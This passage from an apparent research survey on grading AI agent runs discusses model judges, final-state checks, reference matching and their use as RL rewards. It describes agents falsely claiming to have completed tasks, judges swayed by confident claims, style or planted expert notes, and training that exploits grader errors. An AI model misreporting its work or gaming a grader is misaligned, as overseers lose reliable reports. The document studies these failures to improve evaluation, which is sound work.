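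After the annotators gave their verdicts, the team showed them the verifier's verdicts. The annotators then changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, nearly always from success to failure. Many had presumably missed a mistake that the verifier found. Some may also have deferred to a confident written explanation, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations for the changes.

Expert labels elsewhere have the same weakness. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' experts had marked as successful, and rejected 8 of them under their own Universal Verifier guidelines. Neither team is necessarily wrong, because they used different criteria. The Universal Verifier guidelines allow small deviations such as rounding a price but count an unrequested side effect as a failure, whereas Lù and colleagues recorded side effects separately from success. The sample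 is also small, and the 95% interval for the rejection rate is about 14% to 44%.

A difference in standards may also explain why WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with people on 85.7% of runs in one study but 64% in the other, even though both studies took their tasks from Online-Mind2Web. The studies used different agents, which could explain some of the gap. Either way, a judge's accuracy needs to be checked again on a new set of runs and labels.

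### Giving the judge access to the environment

A judge that only reads the record of a run cannot check whether the record is accurate. Giving the judge tools lets it open the database or search the web before deciding. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this helps on 155 tasks and 516 runs. The tasks involve finding information online, changing files and databases, and editing office documents.

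For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed each run's actions to rebuild the environment as the agent had left it, so that the judge could inspect it. For the search tasks, the judge could look up the facts in the agent's answer, such as a release date.

Access raised the judges' $F_1$ score, here the harmonic mean of verdict precision and verdict recall, by an average of 0.13, to 0.72. The improvement is substantial, but a judge that passes every run would score 0.67 on a set where half the runs succeed, because its precision would be 0.5 and its recall 1. This comparison is rough, since the set isn't exactly half successes. Shi and colleagues also had to limit the tool-using judges to GPT-5 mini, at a low reasoning setting, and DeepSeek-V3.2 because of cost, so stronger models might do better.

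In the shop, a judge with database access could look up W2 and find that it is still active, whatever the agent told the customer. Like a final-state check, this judge wouldn't catch run E, and it needs an environment that the developer can rebuild. Partly for that reason, *AJ-Bench* leaves out questions whose answers change quickly, such as prices and travel. If the shop already has a test database, a program can check W2's status more cheaply and reliably than a judge can. Giving a judge database access is more useful where nobody has written such a program.

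### Scoring the path itself

Judges can also grade each step, which shows where a run went wrong. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals. For every step, a judge decides which subgoal the agent is working on, whether that subgoal is feasible, and whether the step advances or completes it. Annotators and reviewers spent more than 5,000 hours labelling the same steps.

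The strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was close to human performance on some of these questions and far below it on others. The scores are macro-$F_1$, which averages the $F_1$ for "yes" and for "no" so that the rarer answer counts equally:

| Question about each step | Human | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Has the agent completed it? | 97.6 | 94.3 |
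| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |

Completion is the easiest of the last three to verify, since the result is usually visible on the screen. Progress is harder, particularly when the agent takes an unconventional path. If it opens an unexpected menu, for example, the judge has to predict whether that will help complete the task. A judge also has to assess feasibility to decide whether a failure is the agent's fault. The people marked 15.3% of the cases as infeasible, but GPT-5.6 Sol marked only 5.1%, so using it as a judge would count some unavoidable failures against agents.

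The benchmark provides little evidence about valid alternative paths because Wang and colleagues kept only tasks whose subgoals have to happen in sequence, which would exclude the shop task. Like the milestones in section 3, a list of subgoals leaves the agent free within each subgoal but can still impose one route through the task.

TRACE, from *Beyond the Final Answer* by Kim and colleagues (2026), scores a path without a gold path or a list of subgoals. It keeps an "evidence bank", a running record of what the agent has learned from its tool calls. A judge model uses the bank to assess whether the agent gathered information it didn't need, whether its reasoning relies on anything it never found, and how it adapts when a tool fails. Run B does well because list_orders supplies the evidence for both changes. Run E also does well, because none of the three scores covers the shop's rules.

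## How judges come to favour presentation over what was done

A judge model that sees every tool call may still base its verdict on style, such as long answers, fluent prose or visible deliberation. It may also rely on the agent's claims about its own work, or on an outside cue, such as a note from someone who has already reviewed the run.

These faults are separate, so fixing one may not fix another. Hiding the agent's closing message could help with run D, where the agent tells the customer that both changes are done although W2 is still active. It wouldn't help if a reviewer's note wrongly described run B as a failure.

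### Preference for length and formatting

Detail, tidy layout and careful-sounding reasoning often accompany good work, so a judge may treat them as evidence of good work. Testing this requires answers that differ only in style.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of text answers in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The right verdict was a tie. The bias score is

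$$b=P(\text{prefers the longer})-P(\text{prefers the shorter}),$$

so 0 means no preference. A second set of pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold text.

| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
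| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three judges favoured longer answers, Claude favoured shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Claude's score is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, so it could easily be chance. The evidence for a markdown preference is stronger. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time.

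The preference for length also has limits. When Soumik cut off the end of an answer, so that the longer version was also more complete, each of the five judges chose the longer version at least 88% of the time.

All of these were text answers, not agent runs, and the judges compared two equally good ones. A slight preference can decide such a comparison but may be too weak to turn a clear failure into a pass.

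*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes tests that are closer to grading agents. Each starts with a correct run and damages a copy of it. One test pads the copy with needlessly repeated steps and measures how often the judge prefers the longer run. Another changes the value of one argument and measures how often the judge still prefers the original. In the shop, the first test could compare A with a copy of A that looks up each order twice, and the second could compare A with C.

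KC warns that a judge may choose the smoother-sounding run even when its arguments are wrong, but reports results only for text answers, not for either test. A small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters compared ten original answers each in English and Hindi with copies that repeated some of their sentences. It usually did not prefer the padded copy, choosing it in 3 of 40 English judgements (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%).

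In the test with padded runs, KC treats the padded run as worse, but a run that repeats a lookup still does the task correctly and should pass. If the repeated step is a refund, the padding changes the outcome and the run should fail.

### Belief in the agent's own claims

Run D is an example of false success, the term Advani (2026) uses in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* for cases where an agent says it has finished but the environment shows that it hasn't. The proposed explanation is that judges take a confident statement of completion as evidence of completion.

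Advani collected 9,876 published runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, including 1,730 that the benchmark had marked as failures. Advani then sorted these failures by checking their closing messages against two lists of phrases. The first list contained claims of completion, such as "successfully" and "all set". The second contained admissions and signs of unfinished work, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. A failed run counted as a false success if its closing message matched only the first list.

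This method found 616 false successes, or 36% of the failures. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was only 3% in the telecom domain, where the simulated customer can check whether the phone works. Human labels agreed with the phrase lists on 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures.

Advani then tested whether judges could distinguish about 95 false successes from about 105 true ones. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a random false success a higher failure score than a random true success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

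No judge exceeded 0.64 under any of the prompts, even when three of the judges were given the benchmark's full task specification.

A much simpler program detected false successes better than the judges did. It counts words and word pairs, gives more weight to rare ones and feeds the results to a set of decision trees. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, its AUROC was about 0.83. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the program found 72% of the false successes, while the best judge found 13%.

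Those last two percentages aren't directly comparable. Let $f$ be the share of runs flagged. The share $\pi$ of false successes in a test set is then

$$\pi=\frac{f\times\text{share of flags that are right}}{\text{share of false successes found}}.$$

Half of the runs the program flagged were false successes, as were 58% of those the judge flagged. False successes made up about 7% of the program's test set but 45% of the judge's. Because they were so common in the judge's set, even a perfect grader that flagged one run in ten would have found only 22% of them.

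The program still does better in a fairer comparison, though. These figures imply that it found 72% of the false successes while wrongly flagging about 5% of the true ones, whereas the judge found only 13% while wrongly flagging about 8%.

The program had an advantage because it learned from labelled runs in the same domains. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67. It also can't verify whether an agent cancelled an order, so Advani recommends it only for choosing which runs a person should check. A developer with access to the database could look up whether the order was cancelled.

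Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may come from the labels. If the agent in run C confidently reports the new address, the phrase lists label the run a false success, like D. But a judge that passes C may simply have overlooked the wrong address. The labels also inherit τ²-bench's mistakes. If the benchmark wrongly fails a run in which the agent truthfully says the refund has gone through, that run also counts as a false success. Vaghasiya and colleagues found eight such false rejections in 112 τ²-bench tasks, or 7%. Advani's false successes make up only 6% of all runs, so a similar error rate could account for a large part of them.

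To test the mechanism, Advani compared three judges' scores and found that they rated runs claiming completion as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs admitting failure. This gap isn't necessarily a bias, because an agent that says it couldn't do the task is usually right. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) provides cleaner evidence because it changed only the agent's stated reasoning and kept the actions fixed. This raised the judges' rate of false acceptances.

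Advani also reports that on AppWorld, where judges saw only a list of the agent's calls, they performed near chance at distinguishing false successes from failures that the agent had admitted. But neither group had completed the task, so a judge that correctly failed every run with equal confidence would also score 0.5, the chance level.

### Deference to someone else's verdict

A judge can also receive a cue from outside the run. A shop might first do a quick check of every run and include the result in the judge's prompt, or pass on an employee's comment.

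In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges with tools could resist such cues. The judges could query databases, inspect files or search the web, depending on the task. Each judge graded every run three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then graded the run three more times with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

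Whenever the judge's first verdict was correct, the note attributed a false verdict to an expert. The third column below shows how often such a note made the judge change a correct verdict. The last column gives the judge's accuracy if every run it first graded correctly comes with a false note and the other runs come with no note.

| Judge | Accuracy without notes | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy with false notes |
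|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 38% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 11% | 67% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 24% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 28% | 51% |

The four judges were almost equally accurate without notes, so their accuracy did not predict how differently they would respond to them. How often they changed correct verdicts also varied widely by task. Sonnet changed only 3% of its correct verdicts on software repairs, while Qwen changed 77% on one set of database tasks, although that figure is based on only 47 correct verdicts. Sonnet had produced the software runs itself, which may have made it less likely to fail them.

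Brown and colleagues had three models compare each changed verdict with the judge's original investigation. In 75% of Opus's harmful changes and 67% of Sonnet's, the judge had again reached the right conclusion and then overridden it. In one case, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but marked the run as a failure because of the expert's supposed verdict.

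The other judges more often stopped investigating too early or made up a reason for the new verdict. Stopping early can look like a reasonable investigation. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but instead created its own 12-row table. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real table and rated the work 25% complete. When a note said all the requirements were met, the judge looked only at the agent's table and rated the work 95% complete.

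A judge can be right to defer to an expert. If the judge is right 75% of the time, the expert is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the expert will be right in three out of four disagreements. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the note was true whenever the judge's first verdict was wrong. It led Sonnet to correct 81 mistakes and introduce 78, and Opus to correct 150 and introduce 287. Deferring is harder to defend in the case of the 200 records, because the judge had evidence that settled the question and the note contained none.

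The wording of the note made a large difference. In a separate test, Sonnet had to mark which errors from a fixed list a run contained. When notes attributed the errors to a domain expert, Sonnet marked 80% of the errors it had otherwise left unmarked, compared with 54% for notes from an automated checker and 38% for notes from an earlier model judge. Asking Sonnet to check for the errors, instead of asserting that they were there, had a much smaller effect.

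This could lead judges to reject valid alternatives. If the shop first compares run B with reference A, the matcher reports a failure, and a judge that sees this result may repeat the false rejection it was supposed to catch. On four of Brown and colleagues' five sets of tasks, false reports of failure overturned correct verdicts more often than false reports of success did. On the file tasks, the rates were 50% and 18%.

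### Evidence that judges can resist

The judge in *AgentVidBench* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) did not reward confident presentation alone. The benchmark asks agents questions about videos, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.7, scores how well each run gathers evidence for its answer. For 50 questions, the researchers wrote fake runs that confidently gave the correct answer with plausible reasoning but contained no tool calls or observations. The fake runs averaged 0.096 out of 1, compared with 0.758 for genuine runs on the same questions, and every fake run scored below every genuine one.

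The judge worked from a reference, a list of the evidence that each question required. A run with no tool calls is also much easier to recognise than run D, which has four real calls and one false claim.

A second test was closer to D. The researchers took real runs and removed everything that supported one piece of required evidence, including the agent's later references to it. The average score fell by 0.41, and the judge lowered its rating for the missing item in 73% of cases. But because the references were gone too, the judge never faced the choice it has to make in D, between a claim and a missing call.

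Judges also seem more resistant to bias when they reason before answering, at least for text answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen3 models with and without reasoning. When the researchers made the worse of two answers wordier, the 4-billion-parameter model's consistency score was 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without. When they told the model that 90% of people preferred one answer, the score was 91.8% with reasoning and 86.6% without.

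The results with agent runs are less encouraging. Advani's two reasoning judges, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were no better than the others at detecting false success. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the two Claude judges changed more correct verdicts when they investigated for longer, while the other two changed fewer. Longer investigations may not cause the mistakes, since difficult runs could lead to both, and a false note might make a judge investigate further before changing its verdict.

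### Hiding what the agent says

If a judge believes the agent's claims too readily, the developer can remove them. Advani tried this and several changes to the instructions. Averaging the results for the five judges gives:

| Version of the test | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full run | 0.53 |
| Closing message removed | 0.56 |
| Everything the agent wrote removed | 0.54 |
| Full run, with five completion criteria to verify | 0.53 |
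| Full run, with instructions to go through it turn by turn | 0.52 |

Removing the closing message helped most, but the gain was small. With about 200 runs, each judge's result has a margin of error of roughly 0.08. If the judges' main problem were believing the closing message, removing it should have helped much more. They probably also had trouble working out from the calls and results whether the agent had done the right thing.

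Hiding the agent's words also prevents the judge from checking what the agent told the customer, as section 5 noted for WebJudge. It could even make valid alternatives harder to recognise. If the agent in run B explained that list_orders had shown it everything it needed, this might help a judge understand why it skipped the individual lookups.

Hiding only the agent's private reasoning would be a sensible compromise, but it wouldn't remove Run D's false claim, which is in a message to the customer.

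### Asking for evidence

Another option is to make the judge cite evidence for each requirement before it can pass a run. This should work well for run D, because the judge would have to find a successful cancel_order call and there isn't one. Advani's checklist was a weaker version that asked judges to verify criteria but not to cite a specific call for each one, and it made no difference on average.

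Brown and colleagues tested a strict version against misleading notes. Sonnet had to work out the requirements, cite something specific for each and pass the run only if it had evidence for all of them. They also tried three other remedies:

- a sentence telling the judge not to rely on earlier verdicts
- a short guide to careful judging, based on the judge's past runs
- a second pass that overturns a failing verdict if it doesn't cite a specific failure.

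A remedy can also stop a judge from accepting helpful corrections. To combine the two effects, suppose that the judge is right on 75% of runs and that every note contradicts it. If the notes overturn a share $b$ of its correct verdicts and correct a share $h$ of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

$$0.25h-0.75b.$$

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Change in accuracy, in points |
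|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −6 |
| Warning about earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% | −1 |
| Guide to careful judging | 8% | 13% | −3 |
| Second pass over failing verdicts | 16% | 29% | −5 |
| Evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% | −7 |

Requiring evidence did slightly worse than doing nothing, because it prevented few harmful changes and many helpful ones. This makes sense if the judge already has the right evidence and overrides it. The one-sentence warning worked best, but it was written by people who knew exactly what kind of note the judge would receive. Leaving earlier verdicts out of the prompt is simpler and avoids the problem entirely, though verdicts that are reliable enough may be worth including.

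### Fixing the criteria in advance

Giving the judge fixed criteria for what counts should reduce the influence of style. Soumik combined a five-part rubric with step-by-step reasoning and had the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders. Agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with smaller gains for the other three judges. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the rubric, and higher agreement with people doesn't prove that the judges stopped favouring markdown or length.

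Jayarao and colleagues tested rubrics separately from reasoning. On safety questions, a rubric raised the accuracy of their 4-billion-parameter judge from 84% to 95%, while reasoning raised it to 88%. On reasoning questions, the rubric raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, while reasoning raised it to 96%. The researchers suggest that rubrics help with safety questions because those depend on applying a specific policy. A rubric should also help a judge grade run E, which breaks a rule in the shop's policy.

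Fixed criteria could also prevent a judge from inventing a requirement to justify its verdict. But a judge can still mark a requirement as unmet after confirming that the agent met it, as one of Brown and colleagues' judges did in a file-sorting task.

The criteria themselves need to allow for different paths. An and colleagues had people write down how they found each answer, then turned these notes into lists of required evidence. The notes included details specific to one path, such as timestamps or a tool's name, in 85 of 100 cases, but the final lists did in only one. The condition in section 3 that accepts any lookup showing W2's status follows the same principle.

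### Unusual but correct paths

None of these studies shows that judges reject correct runs because the path is unconventional in style. That isn't a very strong inference from the preferences judges show in text comparisons. A judge that favours visible checking might rate run B as less thorough than run A because it is shorter, but one that favours concise work might prefer it.

The nearest evidence comes from An and colleagues, who report that MiRA, a metric from an earlier video benchmark, penalised valid runs because their logs used frame numbers instead of minutes and seconds. This is a false penalty for presentation, but the log's unusual notation caused it, not the agent's choice of steps.

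One example from Brown and colleagues is closer to a penalty for an unusual solution. The task was to edit a large text file with three different, non-empty macros (recorded sequences of keystrokes). The agent met every stated requirement, but two of its macros were trivial. The judge first rated the work 100% complete. After reading a note that the run had failed, it required the macros to be "meaningful" and lowered its rating to 88%. The note prompted that objection, so the example doesn't show that the judge would have penalised the solution without the note.

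The test on valid alternatives in section 5 can't settle the question either. Gemini 3 Pro accepted correct plans slightly less often when they differed from the reference, but it could see the reference, and the plans differed in their steps and perhaps also in how clearly they explained those steps.

A direct test would need to vary the path and the presentation separately. Researchers could take pairs of correct runs like A and B, write up each run both briefly and at length, and give a judge all four versions. The judge would be penalising the path if it rejected B more often than A in both styles, and the style if it rejected the brief versions of both runs more often than the long ones.

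## What each grader teaches when its score is a training reward

A biased grader overrates some runs and underrates others. If a developer trains an agent on the grader's scores instead of only reading them, the agent learns to produce more of the overrated runs and fewer of the underrated ones.

### How a score becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks and receives a reward for each attempt, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Most of the studies below use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares the attempts with one another. If a group of $n$ runs has rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$ with mean $\mu$, the advantage of run $i$ is

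$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_j-\mu)^2}.$$

Training raises the probability of what the agent wrote in runs with a positive advantage and lowers it in runs with a negative one. A larger advantage has a stronger effect, though GRPO limits how far a single update can move the model.

Suppose five attempts at the shop task produce runs A to E. If the reward is call recall with A as the reference, the runs score 1.0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.126, so A's advantage is 0.2/0.126, or +1.58. The table also shows the advantages from a final-state check, from a judge that accepts D's claim and rejects only C, and from a grader that makes no mistakes.

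| Run | Correct? | Call recall | Final state | Credulous judge | Perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | +1.58 | +0.82 | +0.50 | +1.22 |
| B | Yes | −1.58 | +0.82 | +0.50 | +1.22 |
| C | No | 0 | −1.22 | −2.00 | −0.82 |
| D | No | 0 | −1.22 | +0.50 | −0.82 |
| E | No | 0 | +0.82 | +0.50 | −0.82 |

Call recall teaches the agent to look up orders one at a time, as the reference's author did. It discourages only run B, even though B is correct. The final-state reward teaches the agent to make both changes, but it rewards E as much as A, so the agent has no reason to keep checking identities. If the developer also deducts a little for each call, E scores higher than A. The credulous judge teaches the agent to get the address right, but it also teaches that claiming to have cancelled an order earns as much reward as cancelling it.

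These numbers depend on which runs are in the group. If every run gets the same reward, all the advantages are 0 and the agent learns nothing from the task. If one run scores higher and the rest tie, its advantage is $\sqrt{n-1}$, however small the gap. If a judge gives four good runs 0.90 and a wordier one 0.92, the wordier run gets an advantage of +2.0, the same as if the other four had failed completely. So the slight stylistic preferences in section 6 may be too weak to turn a failure into a pass, but they can still affect training if the judge gives graded scores.

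### Rewarding agreement with a reference

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, reward an agent for making the same calls as a reference. They split recorded runs into single steps and score the agent's calls at each step:

$$R=6\,\frac{S}{S_{\max}}-3+F.$$

$S$ adds up the overlap in tool names, the overlap in argument names and the number of matching argument values. $S_{\max}$ is the highest possible total, and $F$ is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 otherwise. The reward ranges from −3 to 4.

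If update_address takes an order number and an address, run C's call earns three of the four points and gets a reward of 2.5. Run B calls list_orders where the reference has get_order(W1), so it matches nothing and gets −2. The formula therefore rewards a call that sends a parcel to the wrong address well above a valid lookup.

However, GRPO compares only answers to the same step, so it never compares the two scores directly. Qian and colleagues sample four answers per step. If three match the reference, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73 whether it is the wrong address or the valid lookup, so the partial credit makes no difference in this case. The agent also can't show that its lookup would have worked, because the next training example continues from the reference's history.

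Even so, training on 4,000 examples with this method raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall score on BFCL from 42.0% to 58.4%, and its multi-turn score from 4.3% to 18.1%. When fine-tuned to imitate the same examples instead, the model scored 36.5% overall and under 1% on the multi-turn part. Llama 3.2 3B, however, did no better with reinforcement learning than with imitation.

Qian and colleagues also tested the models on Bamboogle, a set of questions where only the final answer counts and the agent can search in any way. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 69.6% to 72.0% and the 3-billion-parameter version from 52.0% to 60.0%. So learning to match a reference didn't stop these models from solving tasks that have no prescribed path. These were small models with weak tool skills, so learning to fill in arguments probably helped them more than copying someone's habits hurt them. Copying might do more harm to an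 agent that already knows several good routes.

Other projects compute the matching reward differently. *MATCH* (2026) describes Tool-N1, which gives an all-or-nothing reward, and Tool-Zero, which changes the strictness of the comparison during training. In the all-or-nothing version that *SpaceTools* (2025) describes, a call in the right format earns 1 if its name and arguments exactly match the reference and 0 otherwise. This reward is easy to compute because the tools don't have to run during training.

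Rewarding recall over a whole run causes a different problem. An agent that can't tell which lookups the reference contains can simply make all of them. Adding A's two lookups to run B raises its recall from 3/5 to 5/5, and cancelling a third order, W3, costs nothing. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, warn that rewards of this kind encourage surplus calls. For a run with $n$ calls and a reference with $r$, they add the penalty

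$$-\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\,n-b)}{b},\qquad b=r+\lceil\beta r\rceil.$$

With their settings, $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, an agent can make eight calls before the penalty starts if the reference has five. The three extra calls could be harmless lookups, but one could also cancel W3. The allowance seems to matter, since Qwen3-4B's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell from 29.0% to 22.4% when the team removed it.

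Their full reward combines recall and this penalty with scores for valid calls, tool names and argument values. Training with it raised all four models' scores on τ²-bench by 3.5 to 6.8 points, while training them to imitate the same data lowered three of the four scores. Removing the recall term lowered Qwen3-4B's score on BFCL by 2.4 points but didn't lower its score on τ²-bench. The remaining terms still compared tool names and argument values with the reference, so this result doesn't show that the reference was unnecessary.

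### Rewarding the final state

AppWorld's tests of the final state can also serve as a reward. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that rewarding only the outcome can be enough to train agents on AppWorld's long tasks. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the fraction of tests passed as the reward in training but requires every test to pass in evaluation.

This partial credit doesn't change the advantages for runs A to E. If C and D each pass one of two tests, the gap between them and the successful runs halves, but so does the standard deviation. Partial credit helps when no run succeeds. In a group with C, D and a run that does nothing, an all-or-nothing reward gives all three 0, so the agent learns nothing. With partial credit, C and D each get an advantage of +0.71 and the idle run gets −1.41. The agent can then learn from the partial successes, although a shop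 might well prefer an agent that does nothing to one that enters a wrong address.

An agent earns the full reward for doing nothing on tasks where that passes the final-state check (section 4). Training on many such tasks could teach the agent to give up, unless other tasks or other parts of the reward counteract this.

### Combining the reference with the final state

*EnvFactory* adds the two rewards together and subtracts a penalty for long runs:

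$$R=\alpha R_{\text{traj}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{state}}-\gamma P_{\text{length}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{traj}}$ measures agreement with the reference's calls and $R_{\text{state}}$ measures whether the final databases are equivalent. The researchers trained agents with $\alpha$ at 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, keeping the length penalty's weight fixed. Equal weights worked best, peaking at 41.38% on BFCL, and either reward alone did worse.

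This is the closest these studies come to a controlled comparison of matching and final-state rewards, but the choice of test may have influenced the result. BFCL's multi-turn grader checks more than the state (section 4), so an agent trained on the final state alone could fail for skipping an unnecessary lookup. A mixture of the two rewards resembles BFCL's rules, so we would expect agents trained on it to score well there whether or not they are better agents. Repeating the comparison on tasks where people have judged the unusual runs would help settle this.

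With call recall as $R_{\text{traj}}$, equal weights and no length penalty, the five runs have advantages of +1.19 for A, +0.40 for B, −1.19 for C and D, and +0.79 for E. The mixture reinforces B, which recall alone would penalize. But it reinforces E more, because E misses only one reference call, the identity check, while B misses two by taking a different route.

Multiplying the rewards makes each one a requirement. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives a run 1 if it reaches the reference's final state and includes all the reference's essential calls with the right arguments, and 0 otherwise. What the agent learns depends on which calls count as essential. If all of A's calls are essential, A gets an advantage of +2.00 and the other four runs, including B, get −0.50. If only the identity check and the two writes are essential, the advantages are the same as the perfect grader's.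 But a run that checked the customer's identity last would still earn the full reward, so the shop would also need the condition on call order from section 3.

Zhong and colleagues also found that training on reference runs can leave little signal for reinforcement learning. Developers often fine-tune a model on correct examples first, and the model may then produce nearly the same run every time, so the rewards in a group are equal and the advantages vanish. To restore variety, the team fine-tuned the model on both good and bad runs, each labelled as high or low reward. During reinforcement learning, they had the model generate the runs in a group under different labels, so that some would probably be worse than others.

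Qwen2.5-7B scored 11.25% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks before training, 48.75% after ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO, and 85.00% with the full method. Judging by the percentages, the test set had only 80 tasks, but the 29-task gap between the last two scores is too large to be chance. The 85% is harder to compare with other models' scores, such as Claude Opus 4.5's 61.25%, because Zhong and colleagues took their successful training runs from the benchmark's reference solutions.

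### Using a judge's verdict as the reward

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, trained three Qwen3 models in simulated apps with three different rewards. One came from a judge that read the run. Another came from a program that compared the database before and after the run and looked at the final answer. The third came from a judge that read the run together with the program's findings. The scores, in per cent, were:

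| Benchmark and model size | Untrained | Judge alone | Program alone | Judge with program's findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, 4B | 54.9 | 51.9 | 55.7 | 64.5 |
| BFCL, 8B | 53.8 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| BFCL, 14B | 61.3 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench, 4B | 15.8 | 15.7 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench, 8B | 26.4 | 26.4 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench, 14B | 36.7 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |

Training with the judge and the program together gave the best results every time. Training with either one alone was sometimes worse than no training. The 14-billion-parameter model lost about six points on τ²-bench when trained with only the judge and seven with only the program.

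Counting results from a third benchmark, MCP-Universe, the judge alone beat the program in six of nine comparisons, though several of those wins were by less than a point. These figures don't really support Wang and colleagues' description of the judge alone as the weakest of the three. Faults in the simulated apps, which a model had written, may have hurt the program's results. If a tool crashes, the program fails the agent for not making a change that the crash prevented, while a judge can see the error in the record. A reliable test database should reduce this problem, and a final-state reward might do better with one.

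The judge's verdicts were also fairly stable. When GPT-5.1 was given the program's findings and graded 100 runs five times each, two gradings of the same run agreed 95.5% of the time. This agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, because a judge that accepted D's claim every time would also be perfectly stable.

A reward can teach things its designers didn't intend. Wang and colleagues ended a run with a reward of −1 whenever the agent broke the required format for tool calls. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on BFCL's hallucination tests fell from 76.4% to 70.8%, while the other two models' scores hardly changed. The team suspects that the format rule encouraged the agent to use tools and penalised it for refusing.

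Qian and colleagues' work gives some idea of what might happen if a judge favoured long reasoning. When they added a reward for longer reasoning to their matching formula, the models, especially the Qwen ones, began to reason at greater length. The BFCL score fell from 46.2% to 33.2% for the smallest Qwen model and from 53.0% to 48.9% for the next smallest, while Llama's rose by less than a point. A real judge's preference would be less direct than a reward for length, but the agent could discover it the same way.

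None of these studies compares matching, final-state and judge rewards with everything else held equal. They mostly report benchmark scores, so it is unclear how far a matching reward makes agents abandon valid alternatives such as B.

### When training finds the grader's mistakes

The Meta researchers who built the ARE Verifier saw it exploited during reinforcement learning and added another check. The verifier wrongly accepted very few of the runs they labelled by hand (section 3), but that doesn't guarantee a low error rate on the runs that training produces.

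Suppose an agent truly succeeds on 50% of its runs, fails in a way the grader accepts on 5%, and fails in ways the grader rejects on 45%. If training eliminates the rejected runs and keeps the other two kinds in the same ratio, the true success rate rises to 91%. But the grader, which used to accept one failure in ten, now accepts every run, including the 9% that fail. The developer can't find those failures by looking at the reward, and further training on it won't remove them.

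## Measuring a grader's errors before using its scores

A grader's own scores can't show how often it is wrong. To find out, a developer has to compare its verdicts with answers from another source. The procedure is:

1. Draw a random sample of real runs from every agent the grader will score, and have people label them without seeing the grader's verdicts.
2. Build test runs with known answers: correct runs that take other paths, copies of correct runs with one fault added, runs that do nothing, and runs that do nothing but claim success.
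3. Grade all of these, then grade the same runs again and count the verdicts that change.
4. Count false rejections and false acceptances separately, for each agent and each kind of fault.
5. Repair the grader where possible, measure its errors on fresh runs, and use them to correct its scores.

For the shop task, B is a valid alternative to A, and C, D and E are copies of A with one fault each. A do-nothing run makes no calls, and a claim-only run makes no calls but tells the customer that both changes are done. If a grader fails the do-nothing run and passes the claim-only run, the claim alone changed its verdict.

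### Four benchmarks checked by hand

Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts check the official verdicts on 496 tasks from four benchmarks. The experts read the full record of each run and resolved their disagreements by adjudication. The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | Main grading method | Agent | Tasks | Disagreements | Rate |
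|---|---|---|---|---|---|
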